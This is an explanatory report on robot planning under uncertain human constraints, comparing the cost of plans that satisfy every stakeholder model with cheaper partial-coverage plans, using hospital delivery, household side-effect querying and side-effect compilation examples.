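# The cost of a plan that satisfies every stakeholder model, compared with a cheaper plan that satisfies only some

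## Two plans for one task, and why covering more models cannot be cheaper

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a starting point, a goal and a list of actions a machine can perform, and works out which actions to perform and in what order. A robot that works among people also has to respect what they want, believe and forbid, but its record of these is often incomplete. Its planner then works with several descriptions of them, and the robot's designers have to decide how many of those descriptions a plan should satisfy.

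A plan that satisfies every stakeholder model is the cautious choice, but it may be slow or expensive, and sometimes it does not exist. A plan that satisfies only some of the models can cost much less. Mathematicians have studied a closely related trade-off in robust optimization. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes an approach in which the decision-maker chooses a set of cases, without having to say how likely each one is, and looks for a single solution that works in all of them. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (Goerigk and Schöbel, 2015) traces the first steps to work by Soyster in 1973. In the cases this report considers, the uncertainty is about people.

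### Plans, costs and models of people

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a planning task by the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the cost of each action, the initial state, and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the machine can carry it out, and effects, which change some of the facts. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if it ends in a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

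A fixed sequence of actions works poorly when actions can have more than one outcome. Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. The solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. This section's argument about plans also applies to policies if cost means expected cost.

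Cost here means execution cost, which is the time, steps, energy or money used to carry out the plan. It excludes planning cost, which is the computation and any questions to people needed to find the plan. Execution cost is easy to undercount. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulated hospital transport from 33,079 real requests at the University Medical Center Freiburg, with robots that shared lifts, chargers and staff with the rest of the building. In one experiment, two robots took up 56.4 minutes of staff time a day per 100 beds, for jobs such as loading and cleaning, and the share of late or unfinished requests rose by 0.37 percentage points. Counting only the robots' travel time would miss both the staff time and the rise in late or unfinished requests.

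A stakeholder model, or human model, describes what one person believes, wants, forbids or will do, in a form that a planner can check a plan against. It can also describe one hypothesis about a person. The model set contains every such model that the system considers possible or present. A constraint is a condition that a plan must not break. A full-coverage plan satisfies the constraints of every model in the set, while a partial-coverage plan satisfies those of some models and breaks a constraint of at least one other. Coverage is the share of models in the set whose constraints a plan satisfies, weighted by probability or by the people involved.

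If a planner is unsure about k separate details of someone's view of a task, and each detail can go either way, the set of possible models has 2^k members. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, gives the example of a search robot in a collapsed building whose human commander has an out-of-date map. The robot has four open questions about what the commander believes: whether each of two passages is open, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. This gives sixteen possible models of her beliefs. The robot has to explain its plan to her, and the paper scores an explanation by the total probability of the models in which it works, so a score of 1 means that it works in all sixteen. Coverage is the same measure applied to plans.

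### Several people, or several guesses about one person

A set of three models can describe three people who each have their own rule, or it can describe the planner's three guesses at one person's rule.

Satisfying a whole set of models is the same mathematical problem whether the models belong to several people or are the possible models of one person. The search-robot paper therefore treats a team of humans as a special case of one human with an uncertain model. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati treat whatever appears in every team member's model as certain and whatever appears in only some of them as possible. One algorithm can then handle both cases, but this construction can add models that nobody holds. Two people who differ on three details generate a set of eight models, six of which belong to no one. A plan that covers all eight may cost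 more than one that covers only the two people's models.

The larger difference lies in what a violation means. With three real people, a partial-coverage plan is certain to break a constraint that somebody holds. With three guesses about one person, it may break nothing. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, draw the line in their work on a robot that sets a dinner table. Two culinary experts may have strong and conflicting opinions about how to do it. Alternatively, the robot may have watched one teacher put out the dishes before the cutlery, and that could be a social convention or a coincidence. For rules supplied by different experts the paper recommends a criterion called maximum coverage, which counts how many rules an execution satisfies. For rules inferred from demonstrations it recommends weighting each rule by its probability. An execution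 then scores +1 times the probability of every rule it satisfies and −1 times the probability of every rule it breaks, so a plan with coverage c scores 2c − 1, and the highest score goes to the plan with the highest coverage by probability. (The paper calls this criterion "minimum regret". Regret more commonly means how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the model that proves true.)

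Both situations can arise in the same house. *Grandpa Hates Robots* (Köckemann, Pecora and Karlsson, 2014) describes a planner for a house with twelve inhabitants, twenty rooms and four robots. The planner has nine rules about living with people. The robots may break seven of them at a "social cost", and the planner keeps the total below a limit. If a job would bring a robot near a relative who hates robots, the planner can move the job earlier or later, or accept a social cost of 5 units. That dislike is a known fact about a real person, but the mother's morning activity is a guess. She is expected to be in the study from minute 60 to minute 106 of the day, either reading or working, and one of the rules protects people from vacuuming while they read. Vacuuming the study before she arrives or after she leaves works in either case.

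### A hospital robot with four routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory. The ward manager has put one part of the building off limits to robots, but the planner has no record of which. The planner has three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true: the off-limits part is the corridor (probability 0.6), the lift (0.3), or the quiet room (0.1). Three indoor routes each pass through one of these places. A fourth route goes outdoors and breaks no rule.

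| Route | Time (minutes) | Probability of breaking the rule | Coverage | Extra time over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Lift | 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Quiet room | 6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Outdoors | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 4 |

Raising coverage from 0.4 to 0.9 takes two extra minutes, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 takes another four. Each tenth of coverage takes 20 extra seconds on the first step, 30 seconds on the next and four minutes on the last.

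The cost gap is the cost of the cheapest full-coverage plan minus the cost of the cheapest plan at a stated lower coverage. In this example, the gap is 4 minutes measured from a coverage of 0.9 and 6 minutes from 0.4. As ratios, the outdoor route takes about 1.7 times as long as the quiet-room route and 2.5 times as long as the corridor. A cost gap is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage it starts from.

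The table also shows how much coverage is possible within a given cost limit. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) includes this as a separate planning problem, in which the goal is to find the plan most likely to work within the limit. The hospital robot takes the quiet-room route whether the limit is 6 minutes or 9, so the three extra minutes don't increase coverage.

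Shah and colleagues have two further criteria that do not require a plan to satisfy every hypothesis. One requires it to satisfy only the most likely hypothesis, which here is the corridor ban. The quickest route that respects the ban is the lift, at 5 minutes. The other criterion drops the least likely hypotheses up to an agreed level of risk. At a risk of 0.1, the planner may ignore the quiet-room hypothesis, and the quickest remaining choice is the route through the quiet room. Both criteria give sensible answers, but neither takes into account how much time it would add to cover the next hypothesis.

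Now suppose the three constraints belong to three real people. The ward manager has closed the corridor, a technician has closed the lift, and a patient's family has asked for no robots in the quiet room. All three rules hold at once, so each indoor route is certain to break exactly one of them. If the three people count equally, every indoor route has a coverage of two thirds. The corridor is the fastest of these routes, so there is no reason to use the lift or the quiet room. That leaves a 4-minute plan that wrongs one person and a 10-minute plan that wrongs nobody.

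The hospital could instead give the three people unequal weights, for example because the manager's reasons are medical and the family's request is about comfort. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the coverage column is unchanged, but the scores mean something different. The quiet-room route still scores 0.9, but it now disturbs the same family on every trip.

If the robot makes a hundred trips through the quiet room, it breaks the family's rule a hundred times. If there is instead one manager with one unknown rule, the robot breaks that rule either a hundred times (probability 0.1) or never (probability 0.9), because the rule does not change between trips. The average is ten violations, but a single run of a hundred trips can produce about ten only if each trip involves a new person whose rule is drawn afresh.

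### Why wider coverage cannot cost less

The times in the table rise from top to bottom because of a general fact about sets. For each model m, let F(m) be the set of plans that reach the goal and break none of m's constraints. A plan that satisfies every model in a set S must belong to F(m) for every m in S, so it lies in the intersection of these sets, which we call F(S). Goerigk and Schöbel define the "strictly robust" solutions of an optimization problem in the same way, with scenarios in place of human models.

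Now add models to S to get a larger set T. Any plan that satisfies everything in T also satisfies everything in S, so F(T) is contained in F(S). The cheapest plan in F(S) costs no more than any other plan in F(S), and the cheapest plan in F(T) is one of those. Hence

min cost over F(T) ≥ min cost over F(S), whenever S ⊆ T.

The same reasoning applies to coverage thresholds. Every plan with coverage of at least 0.9 also has coverage of at least 0.7, so the cheapest plan at the higher threshold cannot cost less than the cheapest plan at the lower one.

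The words "at least" matter because they allow a plan that must satisfy only some stakeholders to satisfy the rest too. The result would fail if that plan had to leave someone unsatisfied. For example, if the fastest route through the building broke no rule, a robot required to break one might well take longer than a robot required to follow them all.

The proof also assumes that one cost measure applies to all the plans. People and robots often assign different costs to the same plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, point out that the plan a person expects can be too costly in the robot's model, for instance because the person is unaware of a safety constraint. If one plan's cost is calculated with the person's model and the other's with the robot's, the theorem doesn't apply, and either plan could have the lower cost.

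If a plan's cost does depend on which model is true, the result depends on how the planner combines the costs. If the planner uses the worst case, covering more models still cannot lower the cost, because a larger set leaves fewer plans to choose from and a plan's worst case over more models is at least as bad. If the planner uses an average, covering more models can lower the cost. Suppose a route takes 10 minutes under one model and 2 under another, and the two are equally likely. Covering only the first model gives a cost of 10 minutes, while covering both gives an average of 6, because the route is faster under the added model.

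Another assumption is that the planner finds the optimal plan in both cases. Practical planners often settle for a good one, so a hurried search can return a 7-minute plan for the easier problem and a 6-minute plan for the harder one. The 6-minute plan also solves the easier problem, so this result means the first search stopped too early and is not a counterexample. Whenever a full-coverage plan costs less than the partial-coverage plan already found, the planner can use it for both problems.

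Finally, the comparison leaves out the cost of breaking a rule. If the planner adds a penalty for this, as Köckemann and colleagues do with social cost, the plan that satisfies every model can easily have the lower total cost.

### Gaps of zero and gaps without limit

The inequality allows the two costs to be equal, and sometimes they are. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes a table-setting robot with a fork, a bowl and a plate in reach and two hypotheses about the correct procedure, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The best way to act on both is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone. If both hypotheses require a plate and a bowl and only one requires that order, following it adds no cost. Shah and colleagues have a similar pair of formulas with the same probabilities, but the likelier one requires only one of the two objects. There the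 full-coverage plan needs one more placement, so it costs slightly more.

Small cost gaps also occur in larger problems. *Robust optimization of a broad class of heterogeneous vehicle routing problems* (2018) used 74 test instances to compare delivery routes that stay workable across a range of customer demands with routes planned for the expected demand. The robust routes were only slightly more expensive, and a suitable choice of range reduced the increase to about 2%. That figure is low partly because the researchers adjusted the size of the range. The uncertainty was also about quantities of goods, so the figure doesn't show how much human constraints would add to a plan's cost.

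At the other extreme, no plan satisfies every model. The intersection is then empty, and the full-coverage plan is usually given an infinite cost. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti et al.) applies the same convention to single plans, assigning an infinite cost to any plan that fails to reach the goal in a given model. If the hospital locked the outside door at night, the robot would have no plan that satisfies every model during those hours.

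Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, consider this the normal case for robots that learn constraints by watching people. A few demonstrations are compatible with many possible constraints, often infinitely many. The region that is safe under all of them is again an intersection, and it can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces. A robot arm in a cluttered home may have no movement that is guaranteed to be safe. They therefore require safety with a chosen probability instead of certainty, which amounts to a partial-coverage plan with a stated coverage.

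*Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (2026) is about finding the smallest set of obstacles to remove when every path from a robot to an object is blocked. With people's rules in place of obstacles, the problem is to find the fewest people who would have to waive a rule. For the hospital robot at night, only one of the three people would have to waive a rule, and it could be any of them.

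Larger cases are harder because joining the best path for each stretch does not always produce the best overall path. In an example from that paper, the best path to a halfway point requires removing obstacles 3 and 4, and the best path onward requires removing 1, 2 and 3. Together they require four removals, but another path through the same halfway point requires removing only 1, 2 and 3. A planner therefore has to keep several candidate paths, which is one reason planning cost may rise along with execution cost.

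### Where the extra execution cost comes from

A full-coverage plan has to avoid some shortcuts. The corridor is the fastest way to the laboratory, but a robot that must allow for a corridor ban cannot use it, even on days when there is no ban. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) makes the same point about chemical plants: a design that hedges against every scenario will generally do worse in the scenario that occurs than a design made for that scenario alone. Engineers call the loss in the expected scenario the price of robustness, a concept the paper credits to Bertsimas and Sim. Precautions can also add cost. Goerigk and Schöbel observe that a railway timetable that had to hold no matter what happened would need so much slack that nobody could use it in practice.

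Constraints can also add little to a plan's cost separately but a lot together. In the hospital, banning only the corridor raises the best time from 4 minutes to 5. Banning only the lift or only the quiet room changes nothing, because the corridor is still open. The separate increases total one minute, but all three bans together add six, because each indoor route was the fallback for another and no fallback indoors remains. Adding up the cost of each person's rule can therefore greatly underestimate the cost of a full-coverage plan.

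The remaining source is commitment, because a single plan fixed in advance has to work for every hypothesis, including those that will prove false. Goerigk and Schöbel describe an alternative that splits the decisions into "here-and-now" and "wait-and-see". The planner must make the here-and-now decisions before anyone knows the true scenario, but only has to ensure that some acceptable continuation exists in each case. Every plan that works for all scenarios also meets this looser requirement, so waiting can never raise the cost of the best plan if the wait itself is free. *A solution robustness approach applied to network optimization problems* (2021) gives the practical motive for such two-stage methods, which is that in many real problems a competitive solution fixed in advance may not be feasible in every scenario.

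The difference is large for the hospital robot. Suppose a sign at the ward door shows which part of the building is off limits. The robot can read the sign, then take the lift if the corridor is closed and the corridor otherwise, and it never needs more than 5 minutes. Without the sign, the only plan certain to respect the manager's rule takes 10 minutes. At least half of that time is lost because the robot commits to a plan too early, and the manager gains nothing from the delay. Chou and colleagues build a version of this adaptive planning into their robots, which plan, move, record any constraints they run into, and plan again.

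A sign does not help in the same way when the three rules belong to three people, because it would list all three closures and the robot would still have to go outdoors.

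## A household robot that may change only what it has been permitted to change

The hospital robot could read a sign at the ward door, but a household robot usually has no sign, and the person who gives it a job rarely lists everything it should leave alone. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies how a robot in this position should handle side effects, which are changes a plan makes that are not part of its goal. Some are harmless, such as the robot's own movement between rooms. Others matter for reasons the robot has no record of. For example, leaving a door open may save time, but it may also let the cat escape. Under the paper's rule, the robot may change only what the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and it may ask about the rest.

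### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues describe the house as a list of features, such as the robot's location, whether each door is open, whether the carpet is clean and where each box stands. This makes their model a factored MDP, which is an MDP whose states are combinations of feature values. The robot knows the whole MDP, including what each action does, but it knows only part of what the user will accept. It therefore sorts the features into three groups: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must never change; and unknown features, about which the user has a view that the robot has no record of. The method assumes that the robot's record contains no errors. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise.

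In the main example, the user asks the robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. On the quickest route, the robot crosses a clean carpet and makes it dirty. On the next quickest, it goes through an open door, pushes box 1 out of the way and opens door 2. The third route is the same, except that the robot pushes box 2 instead of box 1. On the slowest of the four, it walks around all the boxes and only opens door 2. The boxes may hold something fragile, and only the user knows what is in them.

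The paper ranks these routes but gives no times, so the minutes below are illustrative. The last row, a long detour on which the robot changes nothing, is also illustrative. The house has seven unknown features (the carpet, three boxes and three doors), which gives 2^7 = 128 stakeholder models. The last column treats all 128 as equally likely.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Time (minutes) | Coverage |
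|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | carpet | 4 | 1/2 |
| Past box 1 | box 1, door 2 | 6 | 1/4 |
| Past box 2 | box 2, door 2 | 7 | 1/4 |
| Around the boxes | door 2 | 9 | 1/2 |
| Detour | none | 15 | 1 |

In the hospital, each slower route had higher coverage. Here the carpet route is the fastest, and only the detour, which takes 11 minutes longer, has higher coverage.

Treating unknown features as locked covers all 128 models because one of them describes a user who has locked every unknown feature, and a plan that this user accepts changes nothing that users in the other 127 could object to. The planner therefore doesn't need to check each model separately, and satisfying all of them costs exactly as much as satisfying the strictest one. The hospital robot had no such shortcut, because none of its three hypotheses banned all three indoor routes. However, the strictest user may not exist. Few people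 would lock every box, every door and the carpet, but the robot plans for someone who does until it learns more.

### The linear program

A linear program finds the best values for a set of numbers when the objective and all the constraints are linear. Here the numbers are occupancy measures. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The program is:

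maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

subject to

Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀), for every state s′

x(s, a) = 0, for every action a in every state s where a locked or unknown feature has changed

The first line multiplies the reward r for each action by how often the robot takes that action, then adds up the results. If each minute reduces the reward by one unit, maximising this sum means finding the fastest plan.

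The second line requires the number of times the robot acts in state s′, summed over the actions a′ available there (left side), to equal the number of times it arrives there (right side). T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, γ is the discount factor, and δ(s′, s₀) adds one visit if s′ is the initial state s₀. Without this constraint, the solver could count reward from states that the robot cannot reach.

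The third line contains all the robot's information about permission. A forbidden state is one in which some locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value, and the program fixes every x for that state at zero. Because the robot never acts in that state, the left-hand side of the second line is zero there, so the arrivals must also be zero. Any action with even a small chance of leading there must then have an x of zero as well. For example, if a shortcut has a one per cent chance of tipping over a vase, and the vase is locked or unknown, the robot cannot use the shortcut.

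The constraint also rules out temporary changes, so the robot may not open door 2 even if it closes the door behind itself. As an extension, Zhang and colleagues suggest "revertible" features, which the robot may change if it restores them by the end of the task.

If the program has a solution, it gives how often the robot takes each action in each state, and the robot's policy follows from those frequencies. This policy is safely-optimal, meaning it is the best policy that changes no locked or unknown feature, and in this report's terms it is the cheapest full-coverage plan. Solvers also compute a shadow price for each constraint, which the section on estimating the cost gap discusses. Large houses are difficult because the program has a variable for every state-action pair. Approximate methods can handle larger problems, but they may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality, or both.

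The researchers acknowledge that a policy that leaves every unknown feature alone may not exist, and that if it does, the user may find it "unnecessarily costly/inefficient". Their remedy is for the robot to ask the user a question. The answer rules out some of the 128 models, and the robot then plans for all those that remain. It still has full coverage and its journey is more efficient, but the user has to spend time answering.

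### Finding the features worth asking about

Asking about all seven features would tire the user, and some answers would make no difference. The robot's best plan for a possible user is called a dominating policy, and an unknown feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. Box 3 and door 3 are irrelevant in the example because no dominating policy changes them.

The search for dominating policies starts with the most permissive user, who locks nothing. The best plan then crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The algorithm locks the carpet and solves the linear program again. The best plan now goes past box 1, which adds box 1 and door 2 to the relevant items. Locking the carpet and box 1 gives the route past box 2, and locking box 2 as well gives the route around the boxes. If the carpet and door 2 are both locked, only the detour is left.

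Those five runs cover all sixteen combinations of the four relevant features. If a user has locked only box 1, for example, the algorithm can skip that case, because the carpet route was the best plan with nothing locked and it doesn't touch box 1. The same reasoning lets the algorithm skip eleven of the sixteen combinations. The search misses nothing by skipping them, because locking a feature that none of the plans found so far would change cannot alter which of them is best.

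How much this saves depends on the layout. In two of the paper's examples with n carpets, the search solves only n + 1 planning problems, but in another it has to solve one for half of all the combinations. In the worst case, the work doubles with each additional relevant feature.

### One query about a few features

The robot may ask the user once which of at most k features it may change. Zhang and colleagues choose this query by minimax regret. For each possible query, they look for the user for whom a different query of the same size would have helped most. The query's maximum regret is how much better that user's plan would have been with the other query, and the robot asks the query with the smallest maximum regret.

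Suppose k is 2 and the robot has the five routes in the table. If it asks about the carpet and door 2, the worst case is a user who has locked the carpet but permits the robot to move box 1 and open door 2. The robot learns that it may open the door and takes the 9-minute route, while asking about box 1 and door 2 would have led to the 6-minute route. The regret is 3 minutes. If it asks about the carpet and box 1, the robot takes the 15-minute detour with the same user, for a regret of 9. Every query that omits the carpet has a regret of 11, because the user might have permitted the 4-minute route. The carpet and door 2 are therefore the best pair to ask about.

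This query also reduces the expected time, from 15 minutes to 8 if each feature is equally likely to be free or locked. Asking about all four relevant features would reduce it only to 7.5.

Checking every possible query becomes slow, so the researchers' algorithm, MMRQ-k, uses two shortcuts. First, it starts with one query, finds its worst-case plan (the one whose unavailability would cause the most regret), and adds the features that plan changes to a pool. It then considers only queries drawn from the pool, and stops once their worst-case plans add no new features. In the example, starting with box 1 and door 2 adds the carpet, and the pool grows no further, so the algorithm evaluates three of the six possible pairs and never considers box 2. Second, the algorithm skips a new query if every feature it shares with an earlier query's worst-case plan was already in the earlier query, because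 the new query's maximum regret cannot be lower.

### What the experiments measured

In the experiments, a simulated robot had to cross a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with ten carpets placed at random. Carpeted cells had a cost of zero and other cells had a random cost between 0 and 1, so the robot generally did better on the carpets, but it did not know which carpets, if any, the user minded getting dirty. The researchers ran 1,500 trials, each with a new layout, and compared six methods: MMRQ-k, an exhaustive search over the relevant features, a greedy method (chain of adversaries), random queries about relevant features, random queries about any unknown features, and no query at all.

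MMRQ-k found a query with the lowest possible maximum regret every time. The exhaustive search did too, but it slowed down quickly as queries covered more features. With ten relevant features, there are 10 possible queries about one feature and 252 about five. The researchers show its run times only for queries of up to three features. The greedy method was faster than MMRQ-k, as Zhang and colleagues note in their slides, but its queries were worse. It did well on small queries and fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. Once a query could cover nearly all the features, even random choices worked well.

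These results give each query's maximum regret on a scale where the best query scores 0 and a useless one scores 1, so they do not measure the cost gap. In the example, the query about the carpet and box 1 scores (9 − 3) / (11 − 3) = 0.75. The 11 is the maximum regret of learning nothing, and it is also the cost gap between the 15-minute detour and the 4-minute carpet route. In general, the maximum regret of a useless query is the value lost by following the safely-optimal policy instead of the best plan that changes at most k unknown features. The researchers therefore had to compute a form of the cost gap for every layout, but their scale converts it to 1 each time.

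The design also limited how large the gap could be. The left column and top row never had carpets, so a safe path always existed, which is not guaranteed in a real house. The path along them takes ten moves at an average cost of about half a unit each, so the average gap could not have been much more than 5 units.

### When no plan is known to be safe

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) removed the guaranteed safe path from the switch example, so every route changes something the user might mind. The robot has to find a safe policy or prove that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average. It starts with an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free to change, then asks about one feature at a time.

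The linear program also requires the robot to reach the goal states with at least a fixed occupancy. Without this constraint, a robot that stood still would count as safe, because it would change nothing.

In the new example, the robot can cross the carpet, move box 1 and open door 2, or move box 2 and open door 2. The task is impossible if each of these three routes contains at least one locked feature. To show that the task is possible, the algorithm looks for minimal sets of features that would block every route if they were all locked. Optimization researchers call these irreducible infeasible sets. Here there are two, the carpet with door 2 and the carpet with both boxes. A safe route exists once each set contains at least one free feature. Permission to cross the carpet is enough because the carpet is in both sets. Permission to open door 2 and move box 1 is also enough because each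 set contains one of them. Each answer brings the robot closer to showing that the task is either possible or impossible.

The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. In another of the paper's examples, two routes both change one shared feature, and each also changes one feature of its own. The shared feature is free to change with probability 0.5, and each of the other two with probability 0.6. Checking the most promising route first, starting with the feature most likely to be free, takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the shared feature takes 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

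Zhang and colleagues capture this with a simple score. It multiplies the probability that a feature is free by the share of blocking sets that contain it, then adds the probability that it is locked times the share of routes that contain it. The shared feature scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each of the others scores 0.5. The score can lead to a poor first question when a safe route is unlikely. If the shared feature is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the score still ranks the shared feature first, and the robot asks 2.71 questions on average. With a second score, which also accounts for how likely a safe policy is to exist, it asks 2.09.

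In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets and 200 random layouts per setting, both scores came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, while the scores took far less time. The second score also came closest to the ideal on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, where computing the exact optimum was impractical.

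This method minimises the number of questions, not travel time. It stops once it finds a safe policy, even if another question would reveal a much faster one. The researchers suggest then using their earlier method to improve that policy, and list taking the value of policies into account as future work.

That list also includes a robot that answers to several users. Locking unknown features still protects everyone, but permission is harder to get because one person's "yes" does not free a feature that somebody else may have locked. If three housemates would each independently permit a change with probability 0.8, the probability that all three permit it is only 0.51. The robot also has to ask up to three people about each feature.

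### Prices in place of locks

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that a robot using this approach stops working when side effects are unavoidable. They also argue that a user may prefer some dirt on the rug to a job that takes ten times as long. Their argument concerns side effects that are unwelcome but not catastrophic, so it applies better to a dirty rug than to an escaped cat.

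Their alternative is to set a limit, called slack, on how much worse the robot may do its main task in order to avoid side effects. They calculate the least slack that avoids side effects altogether by solving the task with every action available, solving it again with all the harmful actions disabled, and taking the difference. If the second problem has no solution, the slack is infinite. In the switch example, counting every unknown change as harmful gives a slack of 15 − 4 = 11 minutes, which is the cost gap that the 2018 experiments left out. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the last part of the slack may reduce side effects very little. In their example, doubling the slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value removes a side-effect penalty of only three units.

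Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, reverse the default by having the robot assume at first that every action is safe. It then learns from feedback which actions cause mild or severe harm, and it penalizes those actions according to severity instead of ruling them out. The robot chooses where to ask and what kind of answer to request, such as approval, a correction or a ranking of two actions. This makes better use of the user's time, but a robot that has not yet asked about the carpet will drive across it. The paper also describes earlier methods, including the 2020 one, as asking about random states or states along the shortest path. That description does not fit the 2020 method, which chooses each feature to ask about by how much the answer is likely to resolve the uncertainty.

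The simulations also measured how much avoiding harm adds to the cost of a task. In a navigation task where some damage to grass was unavoidable, a robot that ignored side effects had an average task cost of 36.11. One that knew the true penalties had a cost of 51.37, or 42% more, and one that learned them by asking had a cost of 49.18. In a box-pushing task where the robot could avoid all harm by wrapping the box, knowing the penalties raised the cost by 12%, from 39.82 to 44.62, though the standard errors were larger than the difference. These are the costs of respecting one user whose views are fully known. A plan that had to suit every possible user could cost much more.

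The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), tests the method with twelve people in a pilot study in a simulated grid and with thirty people working with a real robot arm. In the paper's running example, the arm has to move a block to a bin without hitting a cardboard box or a glass bowl. Hitting the box counts as mild harm, and hitting the bowl counts as severe harm.

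Other recent work shares parts of the approach without its rule about permission. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) also looks for the fewest questions that lead to a guaranteed policy or show that none exists, but its questions concern unstated subgoals. *MINT* (Fang, Imani and Lan, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate how much an unfamiliar object could affect a plan's outcome, and a language model to word yes/no questions about it. With one to three questions per object, its results were close to an expert's in tasks that included a modified Pac-Man game and a simulated search and rescue. The robot asks only if the estimated effect is above a threshold, much like asking only about relevant features. Below the threshold it carries on without permission, so the method scales to richer settings but does not guarantee that the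 robot leaves unknown features alone.

In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider a case where the true model becomes known just before the robot acts, but designers can prepare only a few policies in advance. They measure regret against the best policy for the true model. Finding even one policy with the lowest worst-case regret is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In their experiments, adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, often bringing it close to zero.

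The switch robot would gain less from a second plan, because one of its plans must be the detour in case the user is the strictest one. With the detour alone, the worst-case regret is 11 minutes. Adding the carpet route lowers it only to 9, because a user who has locked the carpet may still permit the 6-minute route past box 1. Adding a third plan, the route around the boxes, lowers it to 3.

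## A planner that keeps other people's goals within reach

The household robot has one user and may change only what that user permits. In a building with several people, a robot can finish its own job but leave someone else unable to do theirs. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that tries to avoid this. It needs a list of what the other people might want to do afterwards, but it doesn't require their permission.

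### Three ways to count side effects

The planner is for classical planning, where every action has one known outcome. It counts a change as a side effect only if the change remains when the plan ends, so a robot may open a door and close it again, which the household robot could not do. Klassen and McIlraith show in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* that this definition misses temporary changes. If a shopper leaves the front door open and locks it on returning, nothing has changed by the end, although the house was open for most of the trip. The paper also defines a measure that adds up the changes after every step, but leaves computing it to future work.

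In the main example, a robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean at most three cells.

The simplest measure is the number of facts the plan changes. It requires no information about anyone else, but it counts an oily cell in an empty corner the same as one on the only path to the fountain.

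The planner can instead count lost goals. A goal is lost if its owner could reach it before the truck acted but cannot afterwards. All three animal goals are lost if the truck drives straight to the factory, but only one is lost if it cleans the right three cells.

A stricter measure counts the goals that others can no longer reach by the plans they already had. This measure matters if replanning takes effort, or if people don't know that anything has changed. In one of the truck's plans, the raccoon can still get to the fountain, but only by a new route, so the stricter measure counts its goal.

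### How side effects become costs

Klassen and colleagues do not need a new search algorithm. They rewrite the task, a step that computer scientists call compilation, so that an ordinary planner looking for the cheapest plan finds the one with the fewest side effects. To minimise the number of changed facts, they rewrite it as follows:

1. The robot's own actions work as before, but they cost nothing.
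2. Once the robot has reached its goal, the planner can use a new action, "end", after which the robot can do nothing more.
3. For each fact outside the goal, the planner must then add a tick or a cross. A tick is free, but the planner may use it only if the fact has its original value. A cross costs 1 and is for facts that have changed.
4. The rewritten task is complete when every such fact has a tick or a cross.

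The total cost is the number of crosses, so the cheapest plan changes the fewest facts.

To protect other people's plans, the planner marks each pair of a goal and a plan with a tick or a cross. It can use a tick only if the plan would still work, and a cross adds a penalty equal to the pair's weight. The method works backwards from the goal to find what the plan needs. Suppose a housemate intends to take a pan from the rack and then cook. Cooking requires a pan in her hand and a free stove. Taking the pan puts it in her hand but requires it to be on the rack, so her plan works if the pan is on the rack and the stove is free. If the robot has already handed her the pan, she only needs to cook. To allow for such cases, the planner may also use a tick if any final part of the plan would succeed.

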